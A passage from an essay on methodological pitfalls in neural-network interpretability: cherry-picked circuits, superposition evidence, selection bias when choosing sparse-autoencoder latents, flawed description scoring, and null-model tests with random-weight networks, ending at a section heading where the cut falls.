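Casper objected to papers that build their whole argument from one chosen example after another. He granted that there is good reason to show the clearest pictures first, since they help readers form an intuition, and he admitted to doing so in his own papers.

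Casper made the same objection to circuits. *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay by Chris Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, shows how InceptionV1 builds a circle detector from curves, a dog-head detector from eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and a car detector from wheels and windows. Casper found these accounts plausible, but noted that the researchers had picked the circuits from a vast number of possible ones without correcting for how many there were. Two layers of 500 neurons have 250,000 connections between them. If one in 10,000 looked meaningful by chance, a researcher who checked them all would find 25.

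The usual defence is that an existence claim needs only one case. This is a good answer to the charge that the circuits are untypical, but a weaker one to the charge that some of them are accidents, because a long search makes it more likely that the one case is an illusion. The dead salmon also appeared to have an active region until its researchers corrected for the number of tests. A standard correction would be hard to apply to circuits, because nobody knew how often a meaningless set of weights would look sensible to a person. Casper added that researchers can get a network to perform a task just by deleting the connections that don't help, without ordinary training. Finding a subnetwork that does something is therefore not much of an achievement by itself.

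Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warned that the field relied too much on intuition. A vivid picture can make people feel that they understand a neuron whether or not the picture represents it well. In their example, a neuron responds to random static, but a program that searches for its ideal input may produce a plain grey square. They advised researchers to be more sceptical the more intuitive a result feels, and to show where each example lies in the full distribution.

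They also considered existence claims weak. The prediction "We should find neurons that respond to particular features" is testable, but some such neurons might appear by chance, and the network might not need them. A stronger prediction is that switching off a curve neuron will harm performance on round objects, and will do more harm the more selective the neuron is.

Tests of this kind have shown that some famous units are less important than they seemed. For example, one group found a single neuron that tracked whether a product review was positive or negative. Another group later switched it off and found that the network could still detect sentiment almost as well.

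### Can a network do without its tidiest neurons?

The most thorough work on this concerns class selectivity, which is how strongly a neuron prefers one category of image. A common measure compares the neuron's average activation for its favourite class with its average for all the others:

class selectivity = (favourite − others) / (favourite + others)

A neuron that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to only one class, such as buses, scores 1. High-scoring neurons look easy to interpret, so researchers noticed them.

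Early experiments switched selective neurons off in trained networks. One study found them no more important than neurons with confusing responses. Another switched off many neurons at once and found that selectivity helped a little. In a language task, neurons selective for linguistic features mattered more than other neurons. But switching a neuron off after training is a crude test, because the rest of the network has learned to rely on that neuron's output.

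Leavitt and Morcos penalised class selectivity during training, so that the networks had to learn without it. The networks performed about as well as they did without the penalty, and some performed better. In a follow-up study, the less selective networks were also more robust to corrupted images. Biderman and colleagues cite later work that explains class-selective neurons as a leftover from early training.

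This is a good reason not to treat the most legible neurons as the most important ones, but it is limited evidence about clean units in general. A curve detector counts as clean here, yet it scores low on class selectivity because nearly every class of object has curves. Also, a network that can learn to do without selective neurons may still use them when it has them.

### Every neuron in five layers

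The strongest reply to the charge of cherry-picking came from the same circle of researchers. In 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues catalogued all of the roughly one thousand neurons in the first five convolutional layers of InceptionV1. They sorted the neurons into families, such as detectors for edges, colour contrasts and curves, and included a category for those that fitted no family. Readers could therefore see the dull and puzzling neurons as well as the famous ones.

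The catalogue removes selection within those layers, but researchers still chose which layers to include. Early layers of image networks mostly respond to simple visual patterns that people already have names for. An estimate of the share of clean neurons based on the catalogue would therefore apply to early vision and might be badly wrong for the rest of the network, especially its tangled-looking last layer.

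The catalogue also covered only neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of the same network and found more curve detectors, which filled gaps in the known set. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts. Even a complete list of neurons can miss features that a layer represents across several neurons.

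### Cats, cars and one circuit

Researchers can also focus on disorder, as they did with the cat-and-car neuron, which Cammarata says they misread. He thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and the fronts of cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review.

If he is right, the neuron responded to a single feature all along, and it looked polysemantic because researchers described its inputs by the names of objects. But Leavitt and Morcos's advice applies to this explanation too. Most pairs of objects share some shape, and a V is easy to see once somebody has suggested it. A convincing test would measure the neuron's response to V shapes that belong to neither cats nor cars.

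In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found a car feature in InceptionV1 that connected to many neurons in the next layer, including several that seemed to detect dogs. They concluded that the network spread the car feature across neurons that also detected other things, so that later neurons could recover it. *Zoom In* presented this circuit as an example of superposition.

Cammarata now says that it was the only such circuit they showed and the only one he ever saw. He also says that no later neuron reads the combination, so nothing was hidden, and that as far as he knows nobody has published a second circuit with the right structure. He attributes the pattern to ordinary generalisation, in which a neuron extends from one meaning to related ones. In a language model, for example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw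 only the first and last would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

### How much else does superposition rest on?

Cammarata's admission reveals a lot about how the field formed its beliefs but less about whether superposition is real, because most of the later evidence doesn't depend on that circuit.

*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity. For example, one neuron could represent the sum of two concepts and another their difference. Both neurons would look polysemantic, but there would be no superposition because there are no more concepts than neurons. So finding a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition, and explaining one away doesn't refute it.

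Toy models provide independent support. Anthropic researchers showed in 2022 that small networks learn to store more concepts than they have dimensions if the concepts are rare enough. For example, a network can store five concepts as arrows in a plane, 72° apart. To read a concept, the network measures how far the current activity points along that concept's arrow. When one concept is present, it scores 1, its two neighbours score 0.31 and the other two score −0.81. If the network then subtracts 0.31 from each score and sets negative results to zero, only the concept that is present keeps a positive score.

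This fails when two concepts that are not neighbours occur together. Each then scores 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 and is filtered out, while the absent concept between them scores 0.62 and gets through. The arrangement works only if such pairs are rare. If each concept is present 1% of the time, about 2% of the inputs that contain any concept contain more than one, compared with 84% if each is present half the time.

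These models show that superposition is possible and when it would be useful, but they can't show how common it is in real networks, because the researchers deliberately gave them more concepts than dimensions.

Direct evidence from real networks has come more slowly. If a model packs concepts together, some of its connections should be useless or harmful side effects of the packing. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) write in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that no one had been able to identify specific weights of this kind in a trained transformer, the standard design for language models. In an earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers had only suggested that certain unused connections might be examples. Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to study such weights, and measured how much each weight changes the output and whether the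 change helps.

The answer may also differ between parts of a network. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, but not in the neurons, where she thinks it would create too much noise. The residual stream is the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to, and many concepts have to share its limited space. If she is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons while superposition remained an obstacle elsewhere.

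Recent work on neurons gives him some support. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model is active both for a question about password-cracking software and for one about who wrote a Gospel. It adds the word "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for Saint John, although its inputs alone would make it look polysemantic. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Researchers who look only at inputs will miss this kind of consistency.

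But the same authors list several reasons why the field moved away from neurons. Automated descriptions often fitted neurons poorly, representations seemed to change from layer to layer, and facts seemed to be spread over many neurons. Withdrawing one circuit from 2019 would not have answered these objections, so Shone and Dunlap had to run new experiments.

Another challenge to superposition concerns its usual assumption that a network represents each concept as a direction. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. If each direction stood for one concept, adding the vector at a greater strength should produce more of the same concept. Because Hewitt trained the vector to behave this way, the result is another existence proof and doesn't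 show how often directions change their meaning in normal use.

Other researchers have been less enthusiastic about Cammarata's essay than its first readers were. The same news report quotes Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers it little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda, who finds it interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall picture. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. His estimate that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job also needs a separate test.

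The recent case for neurons has drawn a familiar criticism about studying only one model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that neurons are sparse, meaning that only a few matter at a time. According to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), their sparsity figures all come from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model sends each token to a few of its many "experts", or separate groups of neurons. Keeping only the most active 7.8% of neurons in the chosen experts raised the model's prediction error by just 2.9%.

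inneratom-ai allowed the same rise in error in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each one needed. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which fits the claim that bigger networks are sparser. The number of neurons needed per token, however, rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even for the original model, the figure depends on what one counts. Tigges and colleagues had left one expert, which is active for every token, untouched. With that expert included, the share of active neurons kept rises from 7.8% to about 18%.

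## When does an interpretability analysis use the same data twice?

After choosing a network and a task, researchers pick out units and measure how well those units match a concept. If they use the same texts to pick the units and to measure them, they make the same mistake as the brain-imaging researchers who chose and measured voxels with the same scans.

The two steps can overlap at several points in common methods:

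| Task | What researchers choose | What they report | What the two can share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a latent for a concept | The best match among thousands | How well that latent matches | The labelled texts |
| Describing a unit | A description that fits its top-activating examples | How well the description predicts activations | The texts, or texts just as extreme |
| Improving a description | The highest-scoring of several drafts | The winning score | The scoring texts |
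| Steering a model (adding a direction to its activations to change its output) | The layer and strength that work best | The effect at that setting | The test questions |
| Finding a circuit | The components that matter most | How much of the behaviour they reproduce | The prompts |

Reusing data is harmless if the choice of what to measure is independent of the chance errors in the measurement. Researchers can choose random latents, or frequently active ones, and then use the same texts to test whether those latents track sentiment. They can also score every latent and publish all the scores. Printing top-activating examples as illustrations isn't circular either, as long as nobody counts them as evidence for the description they inspired.

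### The best of 16,384 latents

Suppose a researcher wants to find a latent for sarcasm. She has a dictionary of 16,384 latents, the size of many public ones, and 200 texts labelled as sarcastic or not. She correlates each latent's activation with the labels and keeps the latent with the highest correlation. Suppose also that none of the latents is related to sarcasm and that they are independent of one another.

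For a single latent, the correlation on 200 texts is then roughly normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√200, or about 0.071. Let M be the largest of N standard normal values. For any positive number t,

e^(t·E[M]) ≤ E[e^(tM)] ≤ N·e^(t²/2)

The first inequality holds because the exponential curve bends upwards. The second holds because e^(tM) is one of N positive terms, so it can't exceed their sum, and each term has a mean of e^(t²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[M] ≤ (ln N)/t + t/2. The bound is tightest at t = √(2 ln N), where it becomes

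E[M] ≤ √(2 ln N)

For 16,384 latents, the bound is 4.41. The expected maximum is a little lower, about 3.97, so the best correlation will average about 3.97 × 0.071 ≈ 0.28. On fresh texts, the same latent's correlation will average zero.

If the researcher had tested only this latent, a correlation of 0.28 would have been significant at p < 0.0001. About 820 of the 16,384 latents would pass the usual threshold of p < 0.05 by chance.

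Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a study of language model leaderboards, traces the idea to auctions of oil leases. It points out that the curse affects even models tested once on data they never trained on, because ranking them favors good luck as well as ability. For the same reason, a sparse autoencoder latent can get an inflated score on texts that were not used to train the autoencoder if the researcher used those texts to pick the latent.

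The inflation grows slowly with the size of the dictionary. With 12 million latents, the best correlation would be about 0.37. The inflation falls faster as texts are added. With 2,000 texts and the original dictionary, the best correlation would be about 0.09. But the inflation can be much worse for rare concepts, where the normal approximation fails. If only 4 of the 200 texts are sarcastic and a latent is active on only one text, there is a 2% chance that the text is sarcastic, which would give the latent a correlation of about 0.50.

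Real latents overlap, which lowers the expected maximum. If every pair of latents has the same correlation ρ, part of each latent's chance error is common to all of them and can't raise one above the others. This multiplies the expected maximum by √(1 − ρ), so the best correlation is about 0.27 when ρ = 0.1 and 0.20 when ρ = 0.5. Redundancy in small clusters lowers the maximum less. If the 16,384 latents were really 1,024 groups of 16 identical ones, the best correlation would still be about 0.23.

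Some latents will have real effects, and then the researcher can estimate how much of a high score to believe. Suppose that the true correlations are spread normally around a mean μ with variance τ², and that sampling adds noise with variance σ². For a latent whose measured correlation is x,

expected true correlation = μ + (τ² / (τ² + σ²)) × (x − μ)

This applies to the best latent as well as to any other. If μ = 0 and τ = 0.05, then with 200 texts the fraction is one third, and the best latent will have a measured correlation of about 0.34 but a true correlation of about 0.11. With 2,000 texts, the measured correlation will be about 0.22 and the true correlation about 0.18.

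A very strong match needs much less correction than this, because it lies far outside the normal spread that the formula assumes. A latent with a true correlation of 0.8 will usually have a measured correlation between 0.75 and 0.85 on 200 texts, and no irrelevant latent is likely to score nearly as high. So picking the best of many latents mostly exaggerates weak matches, and it can't explain a latent as specific as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

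### Strong examples and random ones

Automated descriptions raise a subtler problem, because researchers often score them on new texts that are just as unusual as the texts used to write them. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard method. GPT-4 described neurons in GPT-2 XL from their top-activating examples, then used these descriptions to predict the neurons' activations on other texts. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

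Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied the method to latents. They took the 20 text fragments that activated a latent most strongly and used five of them to write the description. They then scored the description on another five strongly activating fragments and five random ones, which is called "top-and-random" scoring. Scores were significantly lower when they used only random fragments, as Bills and colleagues had found.

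Adding strongly activating texts to a random sample raises the correlation between predicted and actual activations even if the predictions are no more accurate, because the activations vary more. Suppose a description's predictions correlate at 0.3 with activations on random text. If adding the strong examples makes the predictable part of the variance ten times as large while the errors stay the same size, the correlation rises to about 0.7.

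Cunningham and colleagues agreed that random fragments would be the true test with a large enough sample. But they scored each latent on only 640 tokens, and a sample that small would probably contain strong activations of only the most common latents. If one fragment in 1,000 activates a latent strongly, ten random fragments have about a 1% chance of including one. A researcher would need about 3,000 fragments for a 95% chance. Random-only scores can therefore make a good description of a rare latent look bad. They also found that their latents still beat the alternatives on random fragments, especially in early layers.

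This defends their comparison between methods better than it defends the scores themselves, which don't apply to ordinary text. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) adds that top-and-random scoring penalises predictions that are too low more than those that are too high, so it tends to accept descriptions that are too broad.

Researchers can avoid the dilemma by sampling strong examples more often and then giving each one less weight, so that the estimate applies to all text. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) uses this method, called importance sampling. People judged 180 inputs per neuron, with three raters for each, at a target cost of about $2.20 per description. The method saves money, but the few texts with large weights can make the estimate unstable.

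Another option is to score descriptions separately at each level of activation. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) sorted each latent's activating texts into ten groups by strength and tested the description on all ten. Descriptions written from the strongest examples were concise and specific but did worse on weaker activations. The team would have missed this if they had scored only the strongest texts. Descriptions written from all ten groups had better coverage but were sometimes too vague to be useful.

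A score may also depend little on the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested prediction rules that ignore the description. In the data released by Bills and colleagues, the five texts that activate each neuron most strongly come first. Predicting activity on those five texts and none on the rest gives an average score of 0.227 across 400 neurons, while GPT-4's predictions averaged 0.160. GPT-4 did not see the order of the texts, so it could not have used this shortcut. But a predictor can beat GPT-4's score by telling strongly activating texts from random ones, without knowing which words activate the neuron.

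Chen also showed that correct descriptions can raise scores. On newly sampled texts, one commercial model scored 0.331 with the correct descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Chen recommends publishing each score next to the best score a rule can get without the description. Chen did not show that published rankings of latents or dictionaries are wrong.

### Keeping the best of 25 drafts

*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes all 458,752 neurons in the feed-forward layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A language model wrote 25 descriptions of each neuron, and the team kept the one that scored best on a validation set. They mostly reported scores from that same validation set, because rescoring the chosen descriptions on separate test data would have taken 116 GPU hours.

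This is circular, but it did little harm. The team checked 100 random neurons on the test data, and the scores differed by only 0.04 on average. The drafts for a neuron can vary widely in quality. For one neuron that responds to fragments such as "ab" and "stab", five drafts scored between 0.01 and 0.86. With differences that large, the best score mostly reflects a better description rather than luck.

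The choice of scorer mattered more. Choi and colleagues had trained their own model to predict activations, using descriptions from a similar description-writing model. On the test data, the automated descriptions averaged 0.61 with this scorer but only 0.38 with a general-purpose model without that training. The trained scorer may be better at the task, but the team acknowledged that it could have learned patterns that mean nothing to a person. The automated descriptions beat a human expert's with both scorers, by 0.61 to 0.55 with the trained one and 0.38 to 0.34 with the general-purpose one.

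### Layers, strengths and circuits

Researchers who steer a model have to decide which layer to change and by how much. Suppose they try 32 layers and five strengths on 200 test questions, and the model's true accuracy is 50% at all 160 settings. If the results were independent, the best setting would score about 59% on average. In practice, the results are correlated because the model will answer many questions the same way at every setting. With a correlation of 0.8, the best setting would average about 54%, which might still be mistaken for a modest success.

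Circuit analysis allows more selection because researchers choose many components at once. Suppose that 1,000 components have no average effect on a task, but each one's measured effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1. If researchers average the effects over 50 prompts and select the 20 components with the largest averages, those components will seem to have an effect of about 0.34 each, or nearly 7 in total if the effects add up. Their expected total on new prompts is zero.

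Cunningham and colleagues used 50 prompts to rank latents by how much they mattered in a task like the one about Mary and John. They ranked an older method's components separately in the same way, which makes the comparison fairer. But if researchers judge the chosen components on the same prompts used to rank them, a larger dictionary has an advantage because it has more candidates to choose from. Judging the components on a second set of prompts would remove this advantage.

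Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, looked for latents that predict when two small Gemma models will answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly. They used separate data for each step, with about 60% of the questions in a discovery set and 20% each in validation and test sets. They turned each question into many prompts with different wording and answer orders, so they split the data by original question rather than by prompt. Otherwise, versions of one question could have ended up in both the discovery and the test set.

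The researchers changed the selected latents only on test questions, and changed randomly chosen active latents for comparison. Changing the selected latents shifted the model's preference between answers more than changing the random ones did, but rarely changed the final answer. The direction of the effect also varied with the wording and the order of the answers. So the selected latents influenced the model but did not reliably cause errors.

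### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to choose a unit on one set of texts and measure it on another. In the sarcasm example, a correlation of 0.14 on 200 fresh texts would be significant at p < 0.05, because the researcher would be testing only one latent. If she used the original texts and corrected for all 16,384 tests, she would need a correlation of about 0.32.

Fresh text is usually easy to get, but labelled examples of a rare behaviour may not be. Suppose the researcher has only 200 labelled texts, and one latent has a true correlation of 0.3 with the behaviour. If she searches all 200 texts, that latent has roughly a 60% chance of ranking above the irrelevant ones. If she searches 100 and saves the rest for testing, its chance falls below 20%. The saved texts then give her an unbiased estimate of the correlation, but probably for the wrong latent.

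Chen found a rule by looking at test results, then checked it on fresh data. In the test, which is a common one, a language model is given a text with some words marked and used to classify those words as fitting a latent's description or not. Chen noticed that correct and incorrect items tend to have different numbers of marks, and that a simple rule based on the count was 90.5% accurate (averaged over the two kinds of item). Without changing the rule, Chen then tried it on 500 other latents, where it was 90.2% accurate.

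When fresh data are scarce, researchers can shuffle the labels and repeat the entire search, perhaps 1,000 times. This shows how well the best latent would score by chance, and it automatically accounts for overlap between latents. It requires only extra computing time but, like other corrections for multiple tests, it leaves the selected latent's measured correlation too high.

Data thinning splits each measurement instead of the set of texts. If a measurement x has normal noise with a known variance σ², the researcher draws a random number e with mean zero and the same variance, and calculates x + e and x − e. The errors in the two new values have a covariance of σ² − σ² = 0, so she can use one for selection and the other for testing. Each value has twice the noise variance of the original, and the method fails if she is wrong about the noise. It is of little use when she can collect more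 text.

Selective inference keeps all the data and adjusts the p-value for the way the researcher made the choice. If she picked the best of many independent latents, the adjusted value under the assumption of no effect is

p = P(Z > best score) / P(Z > second-best score)

where Z is a standard normal variable. If the best latent is 4.0 standard errors above zero and the second-best is 3.7, the p-value rises from 0.00003 to 0.29. If the best is at 6.0, it is still below 0.00001. The method works only if the researcher can state the selection rule exactly. Nobody can write such a formula for a latent that someone chose because its examples looked interesting.

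### Knockoffs

A search may produce a long list of latents instead of just one. The usual goal is then to limit the false discovery rate, the average share of false positives on such lists. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) did this with knockoffs, using latents from the small language model Pythia-70M and 4,096 sentences from film reviews.

A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent. It has the same correlations with the other latents as the original has, but the procedure that creates it never uses the labels. Enkhbayar trained a classifier to predict whether a review was positive, using both latents and knockoffs, and compared their weights:

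W = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its knockoff|

For an irrelevant latent, W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of latents with very negative values is therefore an estimate of how many irrelevant ones have very positive values. For a target rate of 10%, the method finds the lowest threshold τ for which

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −τ) / (number of latents with W ≥ τ) ≤ 0.1

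Of the 512 latents tested, 129 passed the threshold of 0.158, so at most 11 can have had a W of −0.158 or below.

Enkhbayar had chosen the 512 latents because they were the most active of the 32,768 in the dictionary. The choice did not use the sentiment labels, so it was not circular, but it left 98% of the dictionary untested. The method needs more sentences than latents, and the computation it requires rises steeply with the number of latents.

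The 10% rate is also only an average over repeated studies, so the error rate in this list could be higher. It depends on an accurate model of how the latents behave, and Enkhbayar used a normal distribution, although most latents are zero most of the time and never negative. The paper also goes too far in describing the other 75% of the latents as noise or spurious correlations. The test may have missed weak effects, and a latent for legal terms would fail it because it has nothing to do with sentiment.

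One of the paper's supporting statistics is circular. Enkhbayar selected latents based on W, then treated their much higher W values as a sign of genuine separation from the rest, with a standardised difference of 1.79. Separating the top quarter of random normal numbers from the others gives a difference of about 2.7 by the same formula. The reported difference is therefore not evidence for the 129 selections, though it doesn't invalidate them.

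### Real differences with the wrong label

Fresh data can show that a difference is real, but not that researchers have labeled it correctly. To find "reasoning" latents, researchers often compare activations on worked solutions with activations on ordinary text and keep the latents that differ most. Ma, Liang and colleagues tested this approach in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, 2026).

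They ranked latents by the difference, in standard deviations, between their average activations on the two kinds of text, and took the top 100 in each combination. In the main experiments, the average difference for these latents was between 0.68 and 1.04. With 1,000 texts of each kind, the best of 16,384 irrelevant latents would reach about 0.18 by chance. So the selected latents did distinguish the two collections, and would almost certainly do so again on new texts from the same sources.

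However, besides reasoning, worked solutions are full of words such as "wait" and "let". Ma and colleagues found the words and phrases that activated each latent most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. Depending on the combination, this noticeably increased the activation of 45% to 90% of the latents.

They suggest that training sparse autoencoders encourages this. In their simplified model, an activation combines one recurring cue with many small components that vary from one piece of reasoning to the next. The penalty on activity sets every component below a cut-off to zero. Suppose the cue has size 1, 100 other components have a typical size of 0.1, and the cut-off is 0.3. The cue has the same variance as the other components combined, but the autoencoder will keep most of the cue and lose almost everything else.

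Ma and colleagues examined 248 of the latents that had not responded to inserted words. They used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to propose what each one detected and to write counterexamples, which were texts without reasoning that activated the latent and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. The model classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning latent. Many responded to stock phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

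This test also involves a search, which favors the verdict that a latent does not track reasoning. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and in the earlier test the team classified each latent by its strongest response across several ways of inserting words. A latent that tracked reasoning imperfectly would probably have failed. Ma and colleagues accept that some latents may combine verbal cues with aspects of reasoning, and that a model may spread its reasoning over many latents.

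## Do the methods find clean concepts in networks that learned nothing?

Fresh texts can show that a latent's high score was not luck, but the score may still have little to do with what the network learned. Researchers can check this by running the whole analysis on a null model, a system they know lacks the structure they are looking for, and counting what they still find. Kriegeskorte and colleagues replaced brain scans with random numbers, and Bennett and colleagues used a dead salmon.

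The equivalent in interpretability is a network with random weights, which has had no training and so can't have learned what a bridge is. Researchers can still feed it text, record its activations, train a sparse autoencoder on them and have a language model describe the latents. They need to run every step on the random network, because any step could create apparent order. If the random network's latents score as well as the trained network's, a high score is not evidence of learning.

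### Five versions of the same model

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this test on the Pythia family of open language models, at five sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- **Trained:** the ordinary model.
- **All weights random:** they replaced every weight with a random number, matching the mean and variance of each original weight matrix.
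- **Random except embeddings:** they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the network.
- **Step 0:** the model with the random weights it had before training began.
- **Control:** the trained model, but with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word looked different every time it occurred.

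They trained a separate autoencoder for each layer they studied, using 100 million tokens of text. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many latents as the layer had dimensions, and 32 latents were active at a time. They drew 100 latents at random from each autoencoder. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote a description of each latent, then used the description to judge whether the marked words in a text had activated the latent. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

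Trained and random networks got similar scores at every model size, while the control scored close to chance. For the largest model, Heap and colleagues also published details of two randomly drawn latents from each of eight layers. These are the averages over those 16 latents:

| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Description score | Token spread |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| All weights random | 0.87 | 0.09 |
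| Random except embeddings | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Step 0 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| Control | 0.49 | 0.54 |

Sixteen latents is a small sample, but the scores follow the same pattern as the team's full samples. The control shows that the scoring model wasn't approving every description.

Other standard measures, such as how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed the activations, were also broadly similar for trained and random networks. The results held when the team used ten times as much text or changed the dictionary size. The team also tried a tiny autoencoder with only twice as many latents as dimensions. It reconstructed activations clearly worse, but its description scores were about the same. So the description score didn't distinguish good autoencoders from poor ones, or trained networks from random ones.

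### What the scores missed

Token spread did separate them. Heap and colleagues took each latent's top-activating examples and measured how widely its activity was spread over different tokens. The measure is based on entropy:

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Each p is one token's share of the latent's total activation. The entropy is zero if a single token accounts for all of it.

In the random networks, most latents were token detectors. One responded to "vegetables", another to the dollar sign, and another to the ampersand, with a perfect score of 1.000. In the trained network, spread increased with depth, from an average of 0.09 in the first three layers listed to 0.53 in the last three. One latent in a late layer, with a spread of 0.64 and a score of 0.90, responded to the beginnings of surnames. Its top examples were all film and television figures, including Lena Dunham, Angelina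 Jolie and Olivia Colman. Nine of the 16 latents from the trained network had a spread above 0.4, compared with none of the 48 from the three random versions.

Description scores can even be higher for the random network, because a latent that responds to an ampersand is easier to describe than one that responds to an abstract idea. In the last three layers listed, latents averaged 0.75 in the trained network and 0.93 in the network with random weights and trained embeddings.

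Spread alone is a poor measure of abstraction. The control had the highest spread because its latents were active on unrelated words. A latent that detects "bank" only when the text is about rivers would have no spread, even though recognizing that meaning requires context. The most informative latents have both a high spread and a good description, and Heap and colleagues saw these in the trained network.

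Some high scores are also hard to explain. One latent in a random network is described as "Polite expressions of gratitude" and scores 0.95, but its five listed examples have nothing to do with gratitude and all contain the letters "cou", as in "couple". This is one of the worst descriptions in the list, but it fits Chen's finding that a score can depend little on the description.

The choice of measure matters in other studies too. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a random network scored higher than a trained one. The measure comes from *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. Researchers switch off selected latents and record how much this changes the accuracy of simple classifiers that read concepts from the network. The benchmark's team warned against drawing strong conclusions from the result, because the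 classifiers were much less accurate on the random network even before any latents were switched off.

### Where the order comes from

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for the order in random networks. The first is that text is already sparse, since any passage contains only a few of all the possible words and topics, and a random network preserves this. Suppose that an input x is a mixture of a few active items:

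x = Dz + noise

Here z lists how active each item is, and is mostly zeros, while D holds the direction for each item. If a random layer multiplies x by a matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z + new noise

The directions change from D to WD, but z is the same sparse list. An autoencoder may therefore still recover the items, even though the layer has learned nothing.

The second explanation is that random networks make their inputs look sparser. To test this, the team created data with 512 artificial features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and compared it with pure noise. Autoencoders needed much less latent activity to represent the artificial data than to represent the noise. The difference was slight after both passed through a small random network. Real word vectors also became easier to represent sparsely after passing through a random network.

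The team left open which explanation matters more for language models. The control kept all the trained layers, but its scores fell to chance once words no longer had consistent embeddings. This suggests that sparseness created by the network isn't enough to produce latents a person can name.

Consistent embeddings also explain the token detectors. Even in a random network, "vegetables" always enters as the same list of numbers, and the layers transform it in much the same way each time, so its activations end up close together. The autoencoders for the largest model have about 262,000 latents for a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens, enough for several latents per token.

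### A hundred random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for other methods. For example, saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a classifier, can still look plausible after researchers randomise the classifier's weights. Circuit searches can also find convincing explanations in random networks.

The paper's own example uses BERT, an older language model, with random weights. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. Several activation patterns correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05. They deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and did not expect these correlations to survive a correction.

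They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from a network's activations. It predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not seen. This result would survive a correction for multiple tests, because a random network still gives "awful" and "wonderful" different activations, despite having learned nothing about either word. The probe can then learn which activations go with bad reviews.

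The paper therefore proposes comparing a trained network with many random ones instead of with guessing. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to B random networks, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for a single test. Researchers who test 12 layers and apply the simplest correction, dividing the threshold by 12, need at least 239 random networks. Running that many is easy with probes but takes a lot of compute with autoencoders. Heap and colleagues needed about 70 GPU hours for each version of their largest model, so 20 random versions would take about 1,400 GPU hours.

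The researchers tried the test on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each:

- **Sentiment in BERT:** every trained layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. The trained network's lead did grow in later layers.
- **Parts of speech in BERT:** only the middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat a simple baseline.
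- **The location of places in Pythia-160M:** the random networks kept their trained embeddings, which by themselves explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the final trained layers did significantly better than the random ones.

BERT may still represent sentiment and grammar despite these results. A lead too small to detect with 1,000 sentences may exist, and a probe can often tell a word's part of speech from the word itself. But the results change what a successful probe is evidence for. The location result, for example, suggests that much of the geographic information a probe can read from the model is already in its embeddings, and that later layers add to it.

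### Four ways for an explanation to fail

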